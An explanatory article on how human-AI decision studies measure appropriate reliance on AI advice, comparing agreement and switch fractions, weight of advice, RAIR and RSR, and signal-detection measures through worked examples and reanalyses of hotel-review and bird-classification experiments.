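# Appropriate-reliance metrics as targets for human-AI decision support

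## How studies count whether people follow AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads a breast scan with a model's assessment beside it, or a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default. Both the model and the person are sometimes wrong. Researchers hope people will follow the advice when it is right and keep to their own judgment when it is wrong, which they call appropriate reliance. Measuring this takes some care, because a person who agrees with a model may have followed its advice or may have already thought the same. Researchers use several measures, which can give quite different results for the same people.

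### Trust, belief and reliance

Reliance is an act, so an observer can record whether a person followed the advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Papers on AI advice still quote the definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that covered automation from autopilots to paper mills. It defines trusting a machine as expecting it to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose.

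Lee and See described trust as part of a chain that they took from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do.

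Stated belief comes near the start of this chain. It is a person's reported estimate of how likely they or the AI are to be right. Unlike an attitude, it can be correct or incorrect. If someone says a model is right 70% of the time, and it is, the belief is calibrated.

A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what people did, because how much people say they trust an AI often doesn't match how much they rely on it. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI also followed it more, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425), and trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even that figure is an unreliable guide to individuals, since the correlation was negative in all three of the groups for which the paper gives separate numbers. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know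 We Know?* (2026) complained of hallucinations and shallow reasoning but still relied heavily on AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as AI advice, but relied on it no less.

For years, most studies of AI advice tried to get people to accept more of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why that goal fell out of favour. Earlier work often assumed perfect advice, which is reasonable for arithmetic but not for cancer diagnosis, where a wrong suggestion can lead a doctor to miss a tumour they would have found alone. Advice providers' interests have also changed. A financial adviser on commission wants clients to accept advice whether it is good or bad, but an organisation that builds a decision aid for its own staff wants them to notice its errors. Selective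 use also offers greater gains, because someone who accepts every suggestion can never be more accurate than the model. Complementary performance, meaning accuracy above both the person alone and the AI alone, is only possible if the person catches some of the model's mistakes.

Judging an AI's advice case by case helps only when its errors have a pattern that a person can spot. When the errors are random and nothing in a case gives them away, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate. Schemmer and colleagues take this argument from research on automation and limit their measure to tasks where many of the errors have a pattern.

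### Recording a decision before and after the advice

Most experiments use a procedure from older research on how people take advice from one another, in which a "judge" decides after hearing from an "advisor". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of studies with an AI advisor to around 2020.

A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction about them and rate their own confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and have to select the features the AI highlighted, as a check that they read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. This sequential protocol records the first prediction to show what the person would have done without the AI.

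In a concurrent protocol, the person sees the advice together with the task and answers once. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, object that researchers usually ask for an independent decision first, although people outside the laboratory rarely work that way. They propose using a statistical model to infer reliance without an independent decision.

The choice of protocol also changes the behaviour under study. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, while those who must commit to an answer first are less likely to accept wrong advice. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) adds that people who answer first may also reject more of the good advice.

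Accuracy can differ a lot depending on whether people answer alone before consulting the AI. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. People who worked alone averaged 33% correct. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start, by clicking on prepared prompts, averaged 49%. A third group could first answer alone and then had to answer with the same prompts available, and their average rose from 38% to 67%. They also used about twice as many prompts as the group with ChatGPT from the start (1.33 per person against 0.63), so some of the gain may come from consulting the assistant more. The experiment was narrow, because ChatGPT's answers were always accurate, so nobody could go wrong by following them, and participants could skip the first answer. Still, the results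 are a reason not to directly compare reliance figures from the two protocols.

A sequential protocol records for each case whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision were right, which gives eight combinations. The last two columns of the table show how two common approaches treat them. One uses only the advice and the final decision. The other, from Schemmer and colleagues, uses two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

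| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | What happened | Label from advice and final decision alone | Rate that includes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Person kept an error that the AI shared | Over-reliance | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Person corrected an error that the AI shared | Appropriate reliance | Neither |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Person rejected a correction | Under-reliance | RAIR |
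| Wrong | Right | Right | Person accepted a correction | Appropriate reliance | RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Person gave up a right answer | Over-reliance | RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Person kept a right answer against the advice | Appropriate reliance | RSR |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Person dropped a right answer that the AI shared | Under-reliance | Neither |
| Right | Right | Right | Person kept a right answer that the AI shared | Appropriate reliance | Neither |

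The labels in the fifth column follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI advice. (Researchers in medicine have a separate name for each of the eight cases.) Some of these labels are hard to defend. In the top row, the person was wrong before the AI gave any advice and the advice did not change their answer, yet the case counts as over-reliance. The bottom row counts as appropriate reliance, although the person may have paid no attention to the AI.

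Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four cases in which the first decision and the advice agree. If the final decision is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the final decision is different, the person has followed neither the AI nor their own first judgment. Such changes may be rare, at least when there are only two possible answers. Before the main experiment of *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), ten students tried the task, and none of them changed an answer that the AI confirmed. The researchers then showed advice only when it contradicted the participant. This saved time, but participants also learned that any advice they saw would disagree with them.

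### Five measures on ten decisions

An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. A clerk estimates the chance, in percent, that each of ten parcels will arrive late. An AI gives its own estimate, and the clerk then gives a final one. An estimate above 50 counts as a decision that the parcel will be late, and one below 50 as a decision that it will be on time.

| Parcel | Outcome | First estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
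|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late | 70 (right) | 80 (right) | 75 (right) | 0.50 |
| 2 | On time | 30 (right) | 20 (right) | 20 (right) | 1.00 |
| 3 | Late | 80 (right) | 80 (right) | 80 (right) | Undefined |
| 4 | On time | 60 (wrong) | 80 (wrong) | 70 (wrong) | 0.50 |
| 5 | Late | 40 (wrong) | 80 (right) | 70 (right) | 0.75 |
| 6 | On time | 60 (wrong) | 20 (right) | 40 (right) | 0.50 |
| 7 | Late | 20 (wrong) | 70 (right) | 40 (wrong) | 0.40 |
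| 8 | On time | 40 (right) | 90 (wrong) | 90 (wrong) | 1.00 |
| 9 | Late | 60 (right) | 40 (wrong) | 45 (wrong) | 0.75 |
| 10 | Late | 90 (right) | 40 (wrong) | 90 (right) | 0.00 |

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for four measures that work on the yes-or-no decisions.

The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. Here it is 8 out of 10, since every decision matches except those on parcels 7 and 10. On four of those eight, the clerk already agreed with the AI before seeing its estimate, so the fraction can make reliance look heavier than it was.

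The switch fraction leaves those four out. It is the share of cases in which the person changed to the advice, out of those where their first decision differed from it. The clerk and the AI disagreed on six parcels, and the clerk switched on four of them (5, 6, 8 and 9), so the switch fraction is 67%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used both fractions to measure what they called trust. They considered the switch fraction stricter because switching takes a deliberate act.

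Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right, here 6 out of 10. The clerk's first decisions and the AI's advice were also each right 6 times. Accuracy with initial disagreement is the share of right final decisions among the six parcels where the clerk and the AI first disagreed. The clerk's final decision was right for three of them (5, 6 and 10), or 50%.

The agreement and switch fractions don't reflect whether the advice was good. Suppose the clerk had switched on parcel 7 and held firm on parcel 9. The agreement fraction would still be 8 out of 10 and the switch fraction 4 out of 6, but accuracy would rise to 8 out of 10, and accuracy with initial disagreement to 5 out of 6. Neither reliance fraction would show that the clerk was now much better at using the AI.

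Accuracy with initial disagreement has a different weakness, in that it can give the same score to people who defer too much and people who defer too little. A clerk who always followed the AI would get parcels 5, 6 and 7 right, and one who never followed it would get parcels 8, 9 and 10 right. Both would score 50%, the same as the clerk in the table. This is the main argument for reporting two rates instead of a single number for correctness.

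A combined rate can also mislead in experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. In two comparisons, the overall rate of appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points when the AI explained its advice. But people were no better at overriding wrong advice. They did so 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong. When an AI is right more often than wrong, a combined rate can rise simply because people follow the AI more often.

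Measures with the same name can differ. One common measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the person ended up following. For the clerk, this is three out of four (parcels 4, 8 and 9), or 75%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis counts only right first decisions that turned wrong and divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives two out of six, or 33%. Readers who compare over-reliance rates across papers need to check what each one divides by.

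The fifth measure, weight of advice, uses the estimates themselves. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

It is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person covered. Zero means that the person did not move, 1 means that they adopted the advice in full, and 0.5 means that they split the difference. A negative value means that they moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 that they overshot it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down. In their version people who moved less would score higher, and someone who ignored the advice would produce a division by zero.)

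*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) explains why checking how close the final answer is to the advice is not enough. The clerk's final estimate equals the AI's for both parcel 3 and parcel 8, but the clerk started at the AI's estimate on parcel 3 and moved 50 points to reach it on parcel 8. Weight of advice also captures partial movement. On parcel 7, the clerk moved 40% of the way toward the AI's estimate without crossing the line, which the switch fraction counts as no reliance.

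The clerk's average is 0.60 over nine parcels. Parcel 3 is excluded because the clerk's first estimate already matched the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar average, 0.51, among pathology experts, and also excluded cases that would have required division by zero. First estimates that are very close to the advice are a worse problem because they stay in the data. If the clerk had begun parcel 3 at 79 and finished at 85, its weight would be 6, and the average for all ten parcels would be 1.14, which is more than full adoption. Like the switch fraction, weight of advice also ignores whether the person or the advice was right. Parcels 5 and 9 both score 0.75, though the advice helped with one and did harm with the other.

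All five measures need a definite final answer, and the switch fraction, accuracy with initial disagreement and weight of advice also need an answer from before the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with chat assistants rarely include either. People ask, refine and ask again, and they may accept an argument but reject the recommendation it supports. For writing or coding, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version. For personal advice, which often has no correct answer to score against, they suggest checking whether people reached their goals, perhaps weeks later.

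### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 and kept 22 of 729 results. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so all 22 used measures meant to separate good reliance from bad. The field as a whole probably uses cruder measures.

Even this selected group of studies had no standard measure of reliance. Ten judged it from the final decisions, without measuring whether the advice had changed anyone's mind. Another ten used RAIR and RSR, which date only from 2023. The other two measured whether the AI's influence made people's decisions better or worse. Accuracy was the most common metric, reported in 16 studies. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance, so there is less evidence about people rejecting good advice than about people following bad advice.

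The designs were more alike. Twenty studies used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Twenty recruited novices, mostly crowd workers who do small paid tasks online, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Research on appropriate reliance is therefore based mostly on novices who had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The same numbers may not hold for a trained clinician who sees a model's output before making a judgment.

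Twenty of the 22 studies also asked people for their impressions, such as how confident they were or how far they trusted the system. Researchers evidently care about what people think as well as what they do, and a designer could try to improve either one. The first possible target is correct belief, which means people know how often the AI is right and how often they are right themselves. The second is correct action on each piece of advice. People can meet one target without meeting the other. The clerk might accurately say that the AI is right about six times in ten, yet still have followed it on three of the four parcels where it was wrong. Another clerk might think the AI almost infallible but check every estimate out of habit, and so catch most of its errors.

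Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to observe what people believe about an AI or what they do with its advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat records contain what users say next but reveal little of what they privately believe or later decide. A designer may therefore have to decide whether the system should try to correct people's beliefs about the AI or their use of its advice before knowing much about either.

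## Hotel reviews and the two-part measure of appropriate reliance

RAIR and RSR measure what people do with an AI's advice, regardless of what they believe about it. Schemmer and colleagues demonstrated the two rates in an experiment where people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The experiment shows clearly how the rates work and how easy they are to misread, because people can score well on one of them just by refusing to change their answers.

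### Counting only disagreements

Many studies judge reliance more simply, by how often people end up agreeing with right advice and how often they end up rejecting wrong advice. Neither measure accounts for what people thought before they saw the advice. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an early report on the hotel-review experiment, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI that is right on ten cases and wrong on ten. In the example, a person is also right on ten of the twenty before seeing any advice, and the AI is right on eight of those ten.

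Suppose also that each question has only two possible answers, and that this person ignores the AI completely. Their final answers still match the AI's on eight of the ten cases where its advice is right, which looks like a healthy willingness to follow it. They also match on eight of the ten cases where its advice is wrong, which looks like severe over-reliance.

The example shows why Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person's first decision and the AI's advice agree. They add that it matters ethically whether a person made a mistake because of the AI or would have made it alone.

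Two kinds of case remain. Let CA be the number of cases in which only the AI is right, and IA the number in which only the person is right at first. Then:

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ CA

RSR = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ IA

The person who ignores the AI has a RAIR of 0% (none out of two) and an RSR of 100% (two out of two), which describes them correctly. In the parcel example, only the AI was right about parcels 5, 6 and 7, and the clerk switched to its answer on two of them, for a RAIR of 67%. Only the clerk was right at first about parcels 8, 9 and 10, and kept the right answer on just one, for an RSR of 33%. Schemmer and colleagues treat a perfect score, 100% on both rates, as a theoretical goal because some of an AI's errors are random.

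Researchers can apply the formulas to everyone's decisions together, or calculate each person's rates first and then average them. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, show with two imaginary participants that the results can differ. Each participant makes one mistake, and one rejects the AI's correction while the other accepts it, so the pooled RAIR is 50%. If the second participant had made two mistakes and accepted both corrections, the average of the individual rates would still be 50%, but the pooled RAIR would rise to 67% because pooling gives more weight to people who were worse at the task to begin with.

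Averaging individual rates avoids this, but some people have no rate to average. If all of a person's first answers match the AI's, both formulas divide zero by zero. Casolin and colleagues count missing rates as 50%. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, replace a missing RAIR with the participant's group average. Individual rates are also coarse. A person who answers 16 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with the AI on half of them has about four cases for each rate, so one decision can move a rate by 25 percentage points.

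### The hotel-review experiment

The reviews came from a public collection of 400 genuine reviews and 400 fake ones written by crowd workers. A simple text classifier supplied the advice. It was right about 86% of reviews in testing, but the researchers chose reviews for the experiment so that it was right only half the time. Each participant judged 16 reviews, eight with correct advice and eight with incorrect advice, and half of each group were fake. At the classifier's normal accuracy, a participant would have seen incorrect advice on only about two reviews, too few to measure RSR.

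Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and paid them a small bonus for each right answer. They excluded one person who failed a check. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews but none after that, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The experiment used a sequential protocol, and participants rated their confidence after each decision. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict. The other half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier, showing whether each word counted toward "genuine" or "fake" and how strongly.

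| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 100 | 99 |
| Accuracy of first decisions | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Highlighting raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). RSR fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). Explanations had appeared to lower RSR in a smaller pretest, but the full experiment did not confirm this. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations can help people accept corrections without making them give up more right answers. Neither group achieved complementary performance, because final accuracy was not reliably higher than the accuracy of people's first decisions.

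### The chance line

Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 71.9% in the verdict-only group as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. To test this reading, it helps to work out what someone who cannot tell at all would score. Suppose a person switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share *s* of disagreements, whatever the advice. Their RAIR is *s*. They keep their own answer the rest of the time, so their RSR is 1 − *s*, and the two rates add up to 1:

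RAIR + RSR = *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1

On a graph of RAIR against RSR, people who switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong fall on the straight line where the two rates add up to 1. Someone who never switches is at one end (RAIR 0, RSR 1), someone who always switches is at the other, and someone who decides by coin toss is in the middle. A sum above 1 means that the person switches more readily when the advice is right, and a sum below 1 means the opposite. The parcel clerk's rates add up to exactly 1. A clerk who had switched on parcel 7 but not on parcel 9 would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 67%, well above the line.

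The two parts of the measure sum to 1.01 for the verdict-only group. These participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and the gap of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error of about 3 points on each rate. Their high RSR of 71.9% therefore reflects a general reluctance to switch and is no evidence that they recognised wrong advice.

The accuracy figures also fit this account. If someone switches at a fixed rate, their final accuracy is a weighted average of their own accuracy and the AI's:

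final accuracy = (1 − *s*) × person's accuracy + *s* × AI's accuracy

For a person who starts at 55.5% accuracy, gets advice that is right 50% of the time and switches in 29% of disagreements, the formula gives 53.9%, which matches the final accuracy of the verdict-only group. Nobody on the chance line can achieve complementary performance, because their final accuracy is a weighted average of their initial accuracy and the advice's, which cannot exceed the higher of the two.

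The difficulty of the task probably explains much of the result. If people either knew an answer or guessed, an accuracy of 55.5% would mean that they knew about 11% of the answers and that about four in five of their right first answers were guesses. Someone who has guessed right has no better reason to resist the AI than someone who has guessed wrong. Schemmer and colleagues similarly note that people need some knowledge of the subject to judge the advice.

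In their 2022 report, Schemmer and colleagues set the chance level at 50% for each rate separately, which may be where the misreading began. An RSR of 72% is above chance by that standard. But 50% on both rates is only the expected score from tossing a coin, and people who cannot judge advice at all can get any RSR by switching more or less often. The report also suggests that wrong advice may be easier to recognise than right advice, because people who resist it have already solved the case themselves. This may be true, but the gap between the two rates in the experiment does not support it, because people who cannot judge advice also have a higher RSR than RAIR if they switch less than half the time.

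The 50% standard can also be too strict. Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, with advice from an AI that was correct on seven. People who saw no explanations had a RAIR of 41% and an RSR of 89%. Their RAIR would count as under-reliance by the 2022 standard, but the two measures sum to 1.30. Their final decisions were also more accurate than their first decisions and the AI's advice.

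### Separating willingness to switch from judgment

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyse the same behaviour with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. In their terms, RAIR is the hit rate, the share of right advice that people adopt when they disagree with it. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they adopt, or 1 − RSR. Two numbers then describe each person or group:

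discrimination (*d′*) = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

bias (*c*) = −½ × [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination is zero for anyone on the chance line. Bias is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for those who tend to accept it. For the hotel reviews, discrimination was 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it, and bias was 0.56 without highlighting and 0.40 with it. Both groups tended to reject advice and were poor at judging when they should.

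The table compares the hotel reviews with the two bird experiments and with the averages that Berger and colleagues calculated across ten datasets, on topics from skin cancer to deepfake videos. Four of those datasets contained no first decisions from the people who saw advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated the rates by comparing those people with others who worked alone.

| Task and source | Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
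|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | None | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.01 |
| Hotel reviews | Highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 1.08 |
| Four species of black bird (Schemmer and colleagues) | None | 57.8% | 64.9% | 1.23 |
| Four species of black bird | Example photographs | 66.0% | 74.6% | 1.41 |
| Birds of varying difficulty (Casolin and colleagues) | None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 1.30 |
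| Birds of varying difficulty | Highlighted image areas | 33.1% | 83.7% | 1.17 |
| Birds of varying difficulty | Example photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 1.28 |
| Birds of varying difficulty | Examples with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 1.23 |
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | None | 34% | 80% | 1.14 |

People did better with birds, probably because they could see something relevant in the photographs. Before seeing any advice, participants in the black-bird experiment took a test and classified more than half the photographs correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Those who then saw labelled example photographs with the advice improved from this test to a second one at the end, while the others did not. People who learned more tended to have a higher RSR. The examples may have helped people judge the advice by teaching them about birds, although neither reliance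 rate differed significantly between the groups.

In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, by contrast, examples raised RAIR by 8 points and lowered RSR by 9.5, so the sum hardly changed. People accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect, so reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look helpful.

The same check applies to the highlighted words in the hotel reviews. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlighting did more than encourage people to switch, because extra switching would also have lowered RSR significantly. RSR fell by 2.4 points, which was not significant, but with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five. That range includes a fall of nine points, which would cancel out the gain in RAIR.

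The accuracy figures support their argument better. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points in the group with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points in the group without, and the difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02). Switching to the AI's answer more often, regardless of whether it was right, could not have produced the rise, because the AI was less accurate than the participants. The highlighting probably helped people choose a little better.

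Schemmer and colleagues also attribute part of the gain in RAIR to confidence. They report that explanations left people surer of their answers after the advice. In their table, however, confidence rose more in the group without explanations (0.19 points on a seven-point scale) than in the group with them (0.06), so either the text or the table must contain a mistake.

### Trust and a near repeat of the experiment

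After the last review, participants rated their trust in the AI by responding to four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI." Highlighting made no difference to trust, which averaged about 4.4 out of 7 in both groups. But people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, with coefficients of similar size (0.06 and −0.05, both p < 0.01). They were therefore more willing to switch, but hardly any better at choosing when to do so. Making people trust this AI more would probably have moved them along the chance line. The causal direction is uncertain, though, because people rated their trust after making all their decisions.

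Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, repeated much of the experiment and found the opposite relationship between trust and switching. They gave 302 people 24 hotel reviews each, again with an AI that was right about half of them, and modelled their interface on the earlier one. People who trusted the AI more had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, which means that they switched less often. Trust had no reliable relationship with accuracy.

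The effect of highlighted words did not reappear either. In the ordinary condition, people who saw highlighting had a lower RAIR than people who saw only the verdict, although a statistical model covering all conditions showed no clear effect of explanations on RAIR. Haduong and Smith suspect that some highlighting looked senseless, because the classifier could treat a word like "is" as a sign of a genuine review. Participants said they looked for typing errors, odd punctuation and specific details. The result in the original experiment was borderline, so the benefit of highlighted words for this task remains doubtful.

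A third group saw explanations in plain sentences, which ChatGPT wrote to justify whatever verdict the classifier gave. In the ordinary condition, these explanations raised both RAIR and RSR, so they appear to have improved people's judgment of the advice. This is surprising because ChatGPT could have written a justification for either verdict on the same review.

Haduong and Smith also included a condition in which participants had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn a bonus. Among those who received written explanations, both RAIR and RSR fell significantly. Haduong and Smith attribute this to rushed people relying more on the AI, and some participants said they had simply gone along with it. But heavier reliance alone would have raised RAIR. When both rates fall, people have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, whether or not they became more willing to switch overall.

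That willingness may also depend on the experimental procedure. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have to decide first may anchor on their own answer and give the AI's advice too little weight, which could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Their warning is a good reason to doubt that people would reject so much hotel-review advice if they saw it from the start. It matters less for the finding that the verdict-only group could not tell good advice from bad, because that finding depends on the sum of the two rates, and anchoring would raise RSR while lowering RAIR.

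### Beating both the person and the AI

A sum above 1 shows some ability to judge advice, but it does not guarantee complementary performance, which also depends on how often the human and the AI are each right when the other is wrong.

Suppose nobody changes an answer that the AI confirms, and let B be the number of cases in which the person and the AI are both right at first. The AI alone gets B + CA cases right, and the person alone gets B + IA. With advice, the person gets

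B + RAIR × CA + RSR × IA

cases right. Comparing this with each of the other totals gives two conditions:

- To beat the AI: RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA
- To beat the person alone: RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA

People who receive AI advice are more accurate than the AI alone only if they keep a right answer against wrong advice more often than they reject right advice. To improve on their own unaided answers, they must use the advice to correct more wrong answers than the number of right answers they give up.

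Schemmer and colleagues define complementary performance as beating both the human alone and the AI alone, but their formula only requires beating the AI. The verdict-only group's final accuracy of 53.9% was above the AI's 50%, so it satisfies the formula, even though its members were more accurate before they saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues still reached the right conclusion about their own experiment, because they compared final accuracy with the accuracy of first decisions.

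Schemmer and colleagues do not report how many disagreements of each kind occurred, but the numbers can be roughly estimated. If participants were equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, a typical participant in the verdict-only group faced about 3.6 reviews on which only the AI was right and 4.4 on which only the participant was right. Switching gained this participant about 1.05 right answers and lost about 1.25. With highlighting, the typical participant gained 1.43 and lost 1.32, a net gain of about a tenth of a review. The rise in accuracy that Schemmer and colleagues report is larger, at about four tenths of a review, so some of it may have come from reviews on which the participant and the AI had agreed.

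When CA and IA are equal, both conditions reduce to RAIR + RSR > 1. When they differ, complementary performance requires the ratio of the two to fall within a range:

(1 − RAIR) ÷ RSR < IA ÷ CA < RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR)

The range exists only if the rates add up to more than 1, and it widens as people get better at judging advice. For the verdict-only group it runs from 0.98 to 1.05, so the person and the AI would have to be almost equally good. With highlighted words it runs from 0.88 to 1.27. For people without explanations in the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, it runs from 0.66 to 3.67, which allows a much larger difference between the person and the AI. A much more accurate AI would push the ratio below the range for either hotel-review group, even if people responded to each piece of advice as before.

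A group average can also hide differences between people. In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, all four groups achieved complementary performance on average. Participants who were initially less accurate than the AI improved with advice but did not reliably beat it. Those who were initially at least as accurate as the AI did beat it, but only the ones who saw no explanations also improved on their own first decisions, and the evidence for that improvement was weak. Most of the apparent complementary performance came from averaging people who improved on their first decisions with people who beat the AI.

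Complementary performance is uncommon in the wider literature. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people with AI assistance did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not asking anyone to judge advice. A person and an AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In a simulation using the recorded decisions in their ten datasets, this method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

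The second person was only slightly better than people who received advice at telling when the AI was right. In disagreements, they sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates add up to 1.18, compared with 1.14 for people who received advice. Most of the gain came from siding with the AI more often, in datasets where it was right 77% of the time.

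## Disease screening and the effect of base rates

RAIR and RSR describe how a person responds when an AI disagrees with them. How much that response helps or harms depends on the cases, especially on two base rates. The base rate of correct advice is the share of cases in which the AI is right. The base rate of an outcome is how common it is, such as the share of screened women who have breast cancer. Experimenters often change both when they pick test cases, and either change can shift the usual measures even if people treat advice the same way.

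### The same person with a more accurate AI

The table follows a hypothetical person through 1,000 yes-or-no questions with each of two AIs. One is right half the time, as in the hotel-review experiment, and the other is right 86% of the time, which was the accuracy of the experiment's classifier before the researchers selected the reviews. The person is right 55% of the time alone and has a RAIR of 0.39 and an RSR of 0.70, close to the figures for hotel reviews with highlighted words. The example assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that the person never changes an answer the AI confirms.

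| Per 1,000 questions | Calculation | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 86% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 0.55 × AI accuracy | 275 | 473 |
| Only the AI right | 0.45 × AI accuracy | 225 | 387 |
| Only the person right | 0.55 × AI error rate | 275 | 77 |
| Both wrong | 0.45 × AI error rate | 225 | 63 |
| Corrections accepted | 0.39 × only the AI right | 88 | 151 |
| Right answers kept | 0.70 × only the person right | 192 | 54 |
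| Right answers given up | Only the person right − right answers kept | 83 | 23 |
| **Final accuracy** | (Both right + accepted + kept) ÷ 1,000 | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| **Accuracy with initial disagreement** | (Accepted + kept) ÷ disagreements | 56% (280 of 500) | 44% (205 of 464) |
| **Switch fraction** | (Accepted + given up) ÷ disagreements | 34% (171 of 500) | 38% (174 of 464) |
| **Agreement fraction** | (Both right + both wrong + accepted + given up) ÷ 1,000 | 67% | 71% |

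With the weaker AI, the person scores 55.5%, compared with 55% alone and 50% for the AI, which is just enough for complementary performance. With the stronger AI, the same person scores 18 points lower than they would have by copying all of the AI's answers.

Final accuracy rises by 12 points entirely because the AI improves, but a designer who looked only at this measure might credit the way people work with the AI. Accuracy with initial disagreement is a weighted average of RAIR and RSR. It falls by 12 points because the AI's improvement raises the weight on RAIR, this person's lower rate, from 45% to 83%. The fall could be misread as people becoming worse at settling disagreements. The switch and agreement fractions each rise by about four points, which could be mistaken for growing trust. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported the agreement fraction, eight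 the switch fraction and five accuracy with initial disagreement.

The two formulas for over-reliance also give different results here. With either AI, the person ends up following about 61.5% of the wrong advice, but the cases where they give up a right answer fall from about 17% to 5% of all disagreements. A designer could report that drop as a large improvement in behaviour even though behaviour had not improved.

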